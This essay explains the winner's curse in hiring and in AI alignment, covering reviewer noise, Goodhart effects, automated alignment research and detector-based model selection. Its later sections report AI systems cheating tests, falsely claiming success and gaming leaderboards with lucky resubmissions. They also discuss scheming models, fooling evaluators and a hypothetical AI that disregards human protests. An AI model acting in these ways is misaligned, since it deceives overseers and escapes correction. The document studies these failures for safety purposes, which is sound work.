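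For ability tests, newer data support the lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The raw correlation was 0.16. Correcting for noisy ratings, and for range restriction in studies that followed applicants, raised it to only 0.22. With that corrected correlation, the forecast for the top scorer among 50 is about 0.5.

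The older figures may have been more accurate for their time. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, examined 649 validity results from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in ability, apparently because employers now screen by education first. A correction that assumes applicants vary as much as the whole working population is therefore too large. At the extreme, historical corrected results implied that ability explained 42.3 percent of the variation in performance (a validity of 0.65), compared with 2.6 percent in recent ones (a validity of 0.16).

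The figure for interviews may also be too high. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) combined earlier interview studies. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), these studies covered more than 30,000 people, and interviews explained about 9 percent of the variation in performance. That corresponds to a validity of 0.30, which gives a forecast of 0.67.

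For any particular employer, the differences between workplaces probably matter more than this dispute. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of structured interviews is between 0.18 and 0.66 in 80 percent of settings, which puts the forecast between 0.40 and 1.48. They suggest that a cautious employer look at the low end of the range as well as the average. Questionnaires about applicants' past experiences, scored according to which answers have predicted performance, have a slightly lower average validity than structured interviews, at 0.38, but the low end of their range is higher, at 0.26.

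An employer can also measure validity on its own staff, but when it compares tests in small studies, the one that looks best tends to be overrated, which is another case of the winner's curse. Suppose a company tries five tests, each on a different group of 75 employees, and adopts the one with the highest correlation. If all five have a true validity of 0.30, the best will appear, on average, to have a validity of about 0.42. The company will then overestimate both the test's validity and how well the people it hires will perform.

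### When some applicants' scores are noisier

Recruiters may judge graduates of a familiar university quite accurately but mostly guess about graduates of one they have never hired from. Suppose two such groups are the same size and would have the same average performance and the same spread. Each applicant's score is true performance plus noise, and the validity is 0.5 for the familiar university and 0.3 for the unfamiliar one. The employer hires one applicant in ten.

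| How the employer chooses | Hires from the accurately scored group | Hires from the noisily scored group | Average performance of hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores at face value | 23% | 77% | 0.59 |
| The top tenth of each group | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Highest scores after shrinkage | 77% | 23% | 0.74 |

At face value, the noisily scored group gets more than three quarters of the jobs because large errors put more of its members at the very top. Shrinkage pulls those scores much closer to the average, and the proportions reverse. (If the employer hired more than half of the applicants, the noisily scored group would be under-represented at face value, since large errors also put more of its members at the bottom.)

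Someone who saw only the people hired by taking scores at face value would probably conclude that the second group was better. Awtrey, Thornley and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution neglect in performance evaluations*, report five studies, including laboratory experiments and an analysis of existing records, in which people often ignored variability and skew when judging performance. When asked in one study why one group had more elite achievers, participants overwhelmingly suggested a difference in averages rather than spread, even when they could see the complete distribution. A manager who reasons this way might start recruiting more heavily from the group whose scores are least trustworthy.

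#### Is the correction fair?

The case for shrinkage is that it gives the most accurate forecast for each applicant and so leads to better hires. Taking scores at face value is unfair to accurately scored applicants because it in effect rewards others for being hard to judge. An applicant who would perform exactly at the average has a 14 percent chance of being hired if their score is noisy but only a 3 percent chance if it is accurate.

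But shrinkage disadvantages talented people in the noisily scored group. An applicant whose true performance would be two standard deviations above average has a 49 percent chance of being hired if they belong to the first group and a 13 percent chance if they belong to the second. These applicants are equally good, and their chances differ because the employer is worse at assessing people in the second group. The employer will also hire few people from that group and so may never learn to assess them better. If the groups differ by race or sex, many people would object to marking down an individual's score because of group membership, and the law may forbid it.

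Hiring the top tenth of each group avoids the most lopsided results and achieves three quarters of the improvement that shrinkage makes over taking scores at face value. A quota therefore doesn't necessarily lower the quality of hires. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) studies this problem, using "implicit variance" for the difference in noise between groups. It also describes an exception in data from an Indian engineering entrance exam, where equal selection rates could lower quality when there were few places and the real differences between groups were large compared with the effect of noise.

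According to the same work, a fairness rule at the shortlisting stage can make the final outcome less fair. An employer who shortlists equal shares of both groups and then assesses everyone again shouldn't assume that the hires will be balanced too.

A better solution is to assess the second group more accurately. If the validity of its assessment rose from 0.3 to 0.5, an employer would hire equally from both groups under all three rules, and average performance would rise to 0.88, a larger gain than any change of rule can achieve. Both sides of the argument have reason to want a more accurate assessment.

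### When applicants respond to the measure

The errors discussed so far are noise that applicants don't control. But applicants who know what the employer looks for can also change their applications without getting better at the work. This is the adversarial mechanism described earlier.

#### Applications written with AI

Language models have made it very easy to produce a well-written application. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies the effect on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 divides the data into two periods.

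The researchers had a language model rate how well each proposal fitted the job description by answering nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details and understood the goal. Signs of tailoring to the particular job counted double, but a proposal got no points for tailoring if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. The platform also records clicks, so the researchers could estimate how long each worker spent reading the job description and writing the proposal.

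Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailored proposals were valuable as evidence of effort, not in themselves. Workers who spent longer wrote more closely tailored proposals, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. The effort averaged only about a minute and a half, but most workers evidently didn't think it was worth making for every job.

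After ChatGPT's release, proposals became longer and better tailored on average, but employers could learn much less from them. By the last months of the data, a difference of one standard deviation in proposal scores was worth only about $15, although proposals varied more than before. The scores no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer to write were less well tailored. The average number of applications per job had risen from 29 to 63.

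Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by modeling the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removing the written proposals. Employers in the simulation could see only prices, reputations and other basic information. They hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent. More able workers tended to ask for higher prices, and without a proposal they had little way to show they were worth the extra money. Reputation and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability.

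The simulation is more extreme than what happened on the platform, where proposals still had some influence on employers. It also leaves out any improvement AI made to the workers' coding. However, it shows how misleading an old validity figure can be. In the model, the correlation between proposals and ability was 0.55 before ChatGPT, so an employer who picked the best of 29 proposals could expect a worker about 1.1 standard deviations above average in ability. An employer still using 0.55 would now expect about 1.3 from the best of 63 proposals. If the correlation has dropped to zero, the right forecast is average ability, however many people apply.

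#### Interviews led by AI

AI may also help employers collect better information. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants who had passed an initial screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision, so the experiment tested AI only as an interviewer.

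Applicants interviewed by AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, although professional recruiters had predicted worse results. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) quotes the other main results: 18 percent more applicants started work, and 17 percent more were still there after 30 days.

AI interviews led to more job offers than human ones, yet almost the same share of new employees stayed for 30 days. Accepting more people from the same pool usually means accepting weaker ones, so this is some evidence that the recruiters had better information. The extra offers alone wouldn't show that, because the recruiters may simply have been impressed by more fluent conversations. Staying for a month is also only a rough proxy for doing the job well, and applicants had little time to learn what answers work best with an AI interviewer. An employer who adopts the method should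 check its validity again once applicants have had time to practise.

### What an employer can do

#### Add a different kind of assessment

A second interviewer reduces the noise in an interview score, as extra reviewers do for grants, but a different kind of assessment can also correct errors that interviewers share. Suppose an employer adds a test with a validity of 0.31 to a structured interview with a validity of 0.42 and weights the two scores optimally. If the scores are uncorrelated, their combined validity is 0.52, and the forecast for the best of 50 applicants rises from 0.94 to 1.17. If the scores have a correlation of 0.3, the combined validity is 0.46 and the forecast is 1.04. The second assessment should therefore measure something the first one misses.

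Sackett and colleagues estimate that six common methods together reach a validity of 0.61, which gives a forecast of 1.37. Leaving out the cognitive ability test lowers the validity only to 0.56 and the forecast to 1.26. Some employers may prefer to leave it out, because ability tests show a larger average difference between Black and White test-takers than any other method compared. Under the older estimates, dropping the test would have lowered the validity much more, from 0.66 to 0.46.

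#### Try out the finalists

An employer can't give all 50 candidates a trial, but it can pay the five with the highest interview scores to do a few days of real work. Suppose the trial has a validity of 0.6 and its errors are unrelated to the interview's. If the employer combines both scores with suitable weights, the expected performance of the person hired rises from 0.94 to about 1.3.

Trials also make it harder to benefit from a polished application, as long as candidates work under the same conditions as employees. Candidates should be able to use AI if employees do; otherwise, somebody needs to supervise the trial. The 0.6 is an assumption, and a short trial may measure how well people work when they know someone is watching. Employers should therefore keep the trial scores and compare them with later performance.

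#### Correct the forecast before making an offer

Even when the ranking is right, an inflated forecast can lead an employer to pay too much. Suppose one standard deviation of performance is worth $20,000 a year to the company. Taken at face value, the top interview score of 2.25 would make the winner worth $45,000 a year more than the average applicant. The corrected forecast of 0.94 reduces the difference to about $19,000. An employer who relied on the first figure might pay an extra $30,000 a year to hire this person, and would lose about $11,000 a year on average.

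Managers may find it hard to discount an impressive candidate this heavily. In experiments, Hong and Henrich (2026, *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*) found that people attribute success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance. Writing down the corrected forecast before anyone discusses the offer may help. Comparing forecasts should then favor a current employee whose record supports a forecast of 1.1 over the outsider who scored 2.25 in the interview.

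## Judging proposals for aligning AI

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. People in this field may have to choose among research plans, training methods, or formal definitions of the goal an AI should pursue. Experts can rate the plans, and researchers can score the training methods on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) or in experiments on current models. The AI itself, however, uses the definition of its goal to score possible actions, and it may search through far more of them than any committee could.

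A proposal's true value is how well it would work on the AI system it is meant to align, which is usually more capable than any model available for testing.

### Why nobody can check the true value first

An employer eventually sees how a new hire performs, but developers can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers must therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge, without clear criteria, what these results imply about the more capable system, and people may get this wrong in consistent ways.

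Other sciences have the same difficulty, but later work usually exposes the mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. In alignment, a mistake might not be exposed until a company has released a dangerous system.

More studies don't necessarily help, because they may share an error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that rely on the same unnoticed assumption. Suppose we start with even odds that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming drops to 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten results would have come out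 the same whether or not the model is scheming, the chance of scheming is still about 9 percent.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect such errors to be harder to find when AI does the research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and they can produce more papers than anyone can read carefully. Current models already show some warning signs. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples.

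### Ten proposals or a thousand

Suppose the standard deviation of reviewers' errors is twice that of the proposals' true quality. Reliability is then 0.2, the same as for the speculative charities and typical for a single grant reviewer. The figures below are in standard deviations of true quality.

The best of 10 proposals will score 3.4 on average, with an expected true quality of 0.7. The best of 1,000 will score 7.2, with an expected true quality of 1.45. The winning score rises by 3.8, but only 0.76 of that is real improvement.

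If proposals are easy to produce, the larger search is still worthwhile because it reduces the chance of choosing a worse-than-average proposal from 23 percent to less than 6 percent. But a proposal for aligning AI may be better than most others and still not work. Suppose only proposals at least 3 standard deviations above average would work. A field of 1,000 contains at least one of these about 74 percent of the time, but the top scorer is one of them only about 4 percent of the time.

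Better reviews can greatly reduce the number of proposals needed to find a good one. Averaging four independent reviews halves the error, which raises the expected quality of the top-scoring proposal out of 10 to 1.09. With single reviews, it would take about 80 proposals to do as well.

All of this assumes normal errors. But a few proposals may be so persuasive, or so confusing, that reviewers misjudge them enormously. The next table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed errors that have the same standard deviation of 2. (The heavy-tailed errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

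| Number of proposals | Winning score, normal errors | True quality, normal errors | Winning score, heavy-tailed errors | True quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.69 | 3.3 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.12 | 7.5 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.45 | 16 | 0.30 |

With 10 proposals, the heavy tail hardly matters, and the winner is slightly better because most of the errors are smaller. With 1,000, the heavy tail eliminates the benefit of the larger search. A funder with these reviewers would do better to discard 990 of the proposals at random and pick the highest scorer among the remaining 10.

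### When the AI does the choosing

Yudkowsky's argument about AI goals applies the same reasoning to an AI that selects its own actions. It involves three quantities:

- V is how good an action is by people's true values.
- T is the formal target, or how good the action is by the definition that the designers gave the AI. For example, they might define its goal as whatever a certain procedure would infer from human brains.
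- U is the AI's current estimate of T, which it uses to compare actions.

The argument then has four steps.

1. The AI chooses the action with the highest U that it can find.
2. The error in U is the sum of two gaps, U − V = (U − T) + (T − V). A search for high U will tend to find actions for which either gap is large.
3. As the AI learns more about the world, U gets closer to T. It stops choosing actions that looked good only because it had misjudged the target.
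4. Learning doesn't bring T any closer to V, because T is the thing the AI is learning about. A more capable AI also considers more actions, so it is more likely to find ones that the definition rates far too highly.

Suppose the error in the previous example splits into T − V, with a standard deviation of 1, and U − T, with a standard deviation of 1.73, for a combined standard deviation of 2. If the AI learns T perfectly, the expected true value of the best of 1,000 actions rises from 1.45 to 2.29. The winner is still overrated by 2.29, and no further learning will reduce this.

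#### Uncertainty as a safeguard

One possible remedy is to make the AI uncertain about its goal and cautious about actions that might be bad. Yudkowsky thinks this could work at first and then fail. Suppose the designers define T by reference to human brains. A young AI knows little about brains, so it pays attention when people tell it that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in detail and learns exactly what it should do under T, which is to give everyone heroin. When people shout at it to stop, they tell it nothing new about T, so it carries on. The definition was wrong from the start, but people were safe while the AI was still unsure enough about T to listen to them.

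The designers could instead choose a target that the AI can never be sure about. But if no evidence can settle the question, human protests can't count as evidence either. They could also make the AI so cautious that it avoids every action that might conflict with V. Yudkowsky expects that such an AI would hardly ever act, and that its frustrated designers would switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe. The search would then find the flaws in their criteria for safety.

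He has a similar worry about keeping the AI close to actions that people have already approved, because somebody has to define "close". He still thinks such conservative limits are useful because they shrink the search, and he also sees designs that search less hard as useful. A limit that works most of the time could prevent many failures.

The argument establishes that learning won't remove errors in the definition, but not how large those errors are. With the normally distributed errors in the example, a better-informed AI gives better results even though the definition is flawed. The outcome is much worse if a few actions have a huge gap between T and V, and Yudkowsky expects a powerful search to find them.

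#### Worley's stronger conclusion

In 2019, the AI safety researcher G Gordon Worley III concluded that most existing proposals for aligning AI would probably fail under enough optimization. In some proposals, an AI infers people's values from their behaviour and acts on them. In others, people choose among AI systems according to what they observe. Worley argued that every such method selects on something observable that differs from what people want, and that a strong enough search will exploit the difference. He allowed that careful versions of some schemes might avoid this problem. One such scheme is debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges.

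Several readers replied that this proves too much. One noted that Goodhart's curse also affects someone buying apples, who still comes home with decent ones. Worley would have to show that the errors in a particular design are large enough to cause a catastrophe.

Another reader imagined an AI that can rank two options but has no idea how good either one is. It can't be disappointed, because it expects nothing, but it would take the same actions as an ordinary AI with the same goal. The reader correctly concluded that disappointment can't be what makes AI dangerous. But in Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, an AI that only ranked them by the same noisy estimates would still usually pick a bad one.

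Other replies proposed limiting the search, giving the AI a narrow task, or letting it act only when several measures of human goals all improve. Worley answered that weaker optimization reduces the bias without eliminating it. He also expected AI to become vastly more capable so quickly that nobody would have time to notice and correct a problem. Much of the disagreement depends on this forecast. If progress is slower, or if AI reaches a limit well short of unlimited power, imperfect measures that people keep correcting may be good enough.

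Maier, Maier and David (2025) reach a conclusion much like Worley's in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that a trained model never fully satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and the model itself are all limited, and that the objective never fully captures what its designers want. Since nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm, they call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. They think harm is plausibly the default outcome. The mathematical results described earlier don't settle whether it is, because normal errors are usually benign even when they are correlated with the true value, and nobody has measured the errors on which the answer depends.

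#### Designs that need a flawless evaluator

Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher, thinks that some designs create the problem unnecessarily. In these designs, one part of the system proposes plans with the goal of getting high grades from another part. Turner compares the first part to a child who cares only whether his mother thinks he is working hard. If the child is clever enough, he will look for ways to fool her, which he would have no reason to do if he cared about the work itself. Her judgement therefore has to be right about every plan he could think of.

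In 2022, Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train an evaluator that could withstand an AI of equal ability, and about 90 percent confident even if the evaluator was somewhat smarter. Adding more evaluators wouldn't help much, because the AI would still be trying to get past them. He would rather train an AI to value the outcome directly. Such an AI might still overestimate a bad plan and choose it, just as a researcher in a bad mood might pick the wrong one of three projects. But it would want to avoid such errors, whereas an AI that wants high grades benefits when the evaluator overrates its plan.

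This argument doesn't rule out grading an AI's behaviour during training, since an AI rewarded for good work doesn't necessarily end up wanting the reward. The argument also doesn't apply when the evaluator accepts only a short list of plans that people already know to be good.

One critic objected that Turner compared a flawed evaluator with correctly instilled values. Training might instil the wrong values, and a capable AI would then pursue those. Another argued that an AI facing an unfamiliar problem must plan with a learned estimate of what is good, and so could exploit errors in that estimate. Turner's alternative removes the incentive to deceive an evaluator, but designers would still have to find a way to instil the right values and check that they had succeeded.

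### Research written by AI and graded by people

A popular plan for alignment is to have AI write research proposals and have people or other models grade them. Its appeal depends on whether judging a proposal is much easier than writing a good one. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, have been more optimistic about this than the independent researcher John Wentworth.

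Thomas and Kwa modelled the plan as drawing documents at random and keeping those that people rate highly. Their tail theorems apply to this model too, and nobody knows how heavy the tail of true quality is. They therefore argue that the designers of such a plan should either have reason to believe that the graders' errors are light-tailed, or be able to explain why the training process or a link between error and quality will help.

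Kosoy's review describes a case in which the link makes things worse. An intelligent expert's opinion of an ordinary alignment proposal is a decent guide to its quality. But if a proposal contained superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's opinion would be worthless. The manipulation would both raise the proposal's rating and make it dangerous. A second expert wouldn't help, because the proposal would probably persuade that person too.

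A funder can reduce this risk by grading a proposal on test results rather than on its argument. If a proposal predicts that a training method will make a model more honest, someone can train a model that way and measure its honesty. In several recent experiments, AI agents have done alignment research of this kind.

### Did the winning methods hold up?

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, which were often wrong. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

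Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a task about which chatbot reply people would prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data became part of the search. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model many times with different random starting points, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next one. Agents also discovered correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and a limit on submissions prevented them only when it was extremely strict.

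The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to the settings. The best one worked on both, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Claude Achieves 97% Success Rate in Automated AI Alignment Research*. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the strong model's first guesses, which it relied on, were poor.

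In a third, less encouraging test, Wen and colleagues adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could be noise. They suspected they hadn't found the best way to draw out what the larger model knew. The method may also have depended on features of the small models on which the agents developed it.

#### Ten kinds of bad behaviour

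*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment with better protection against overfitting. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults out of small models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

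The agents never saw the test questions. For each fault, their score combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every one to score above zero. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten faults on a separate benchmark that the agents didn't know about and that wasn't used in the ranking.

The best methods also outscored the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed any. But the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. If all 150 had been equally good, the top score would have been too high by about 2.65 standard deviations of the noise. The human researchers also had no chance to test and improve their ideas.

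Using several benchmarks was probably important. When one team worked on hidden instructions with a single benchmark, its winning method achieved 71 percent of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2 percent and −12 percent on two others. In a larger trial on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, three teams each optimized for a different benchmark. All three improved their own scores, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average to scores on benchmarks their own team hadn't used. Some rejected methods had scored very well by making the model refuse harmless requests too.

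#### The top of the leaderboard

A high rank was still an imperfect guide to the best method. For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues tested methods from different parts of the ranking with Petri, a program that holds conversations with a model and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A lower Petri score means a safer model.

| Method's place in the ranking | Petri score, deception | Petri score, hidden instructions |
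|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking did much better than those at the bottom, but methods at the top did little or no better than those in the middle. This resembles the benign outcome described earlier, in which top scorers are good as a group but their order means little. Chen and colleagues point out that the small models may already have been about as safe as half an hour of training could make them, or that the improvement may have continued too slowly for the test to detect. Four methods for each of two faults are too few to distinguish these explanations. Someone using such a ranking could retest several methods from the upper half instead of assuming the first is the best.

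A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, which amounts to deliberately exploiting the winner's curse. One of these reruns reached the top three, and no other kind of cheating did.

In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached a safety score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The 65 percent is probably somewhat too high, because in this test Petri's scores also guided the search.

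These experiments are good evidence that AI agents can find methods that work beyond the scored task, at least when the fault is easy to measure. They are much weaker evidence about faults that have no benchmark, or that appear only in more capable models.

### Choosing with a test or training against it

A developer with a test that detects misaligned models fairly well could train several models and keep one that passes, or could penalize a model during training for failing the test. Matt MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that the first approach is much safer.

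In his example, 10 percent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones will pass on average, so a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. A developer that keeps trying ideas until a model passes will end up with an aligned model half the time.

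If the developer trains against the test, the chance may stay near 10 percent. MacDermott assumes that a small change can turn a misaligned model that fails the test into a misaligned model that passes. Under that assumption, training will tend to make that change and leave the model misaligned.

He compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you stop people in the street and ask them to translate a sentence, those who can do it probably speak French. If you put up a poster that announces the prize and the sentence, people will look up the translation. In the terms used earlier, the poster turns a regressional problem into an adversarial one.

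Choosing with the test helps much less if aligned models are rare or the test is poor. If only 1 percent of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Several tests can work much better than one if their errors are independent. In the first example, a model that passed two such tests would have a 90 percent chance of being aligned.

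The ideas may also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is fairly easy and 20 percent of the ideas work, and a 50 percent chance that it is hard and none of them do. On average, 10 percent of the ideas still work, but a developer that keeps trying ideas until a model passes will get an aligned one only 35 percent of the time, because in the hard case it eventually accepts a misaligned model that got lucky. A long run of failures is therefore a reason to trust the next pass less.

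#### When training on the test can be better

A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that neither approach is always best. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

Training against a test usually lowers the last ratio, because more misaligned models learn to pass. But it may improve the odds before the test. In MacDermott's example, the ratio is 9 and the odds before the test are 1 to 9. If training made the test useless, the ratio would fall to 1, so training would have to produce aligned models more than half the time to be worthwhile.

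That could happen if a model's values form early and then persist. A test that a highly capable model could easily fool might still guide a weak one toward better values, just as some ways of teaching honesty work on children but not on adults. Nobody has shown that AI values behave like this. A developer that relies on this possibility should at least keep a second, different test that it doesn't use in training, since the original can no longer show whether the training worked.

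Some common methods combine the two approaches by scoring a model's answers and then training the model on the highest-scoring ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested this on models with known faults, using a separate reward model to choose the answers. Emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after narrow training, decreased in 75 percent of runs, though by only half a percentage point on average. Flattery decreased in only 10 percent of runs and consistently got worse overall. A developer who had checked only for emergent misalignment would have thought the method was safe.

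Discarding models that fail is also expensive. In MacDermott's example only 18 percent of models pass, so a developer would need between five and six full training runs on average to get one that does. If each run cost $10 billion, few companies would throw away that many models, and a company that ran out of money might release a model that had failed. The reply therefore suggests using good tests on cheaper trial runs to learn which training ideas work before starting a run that the company can't afford to discard.
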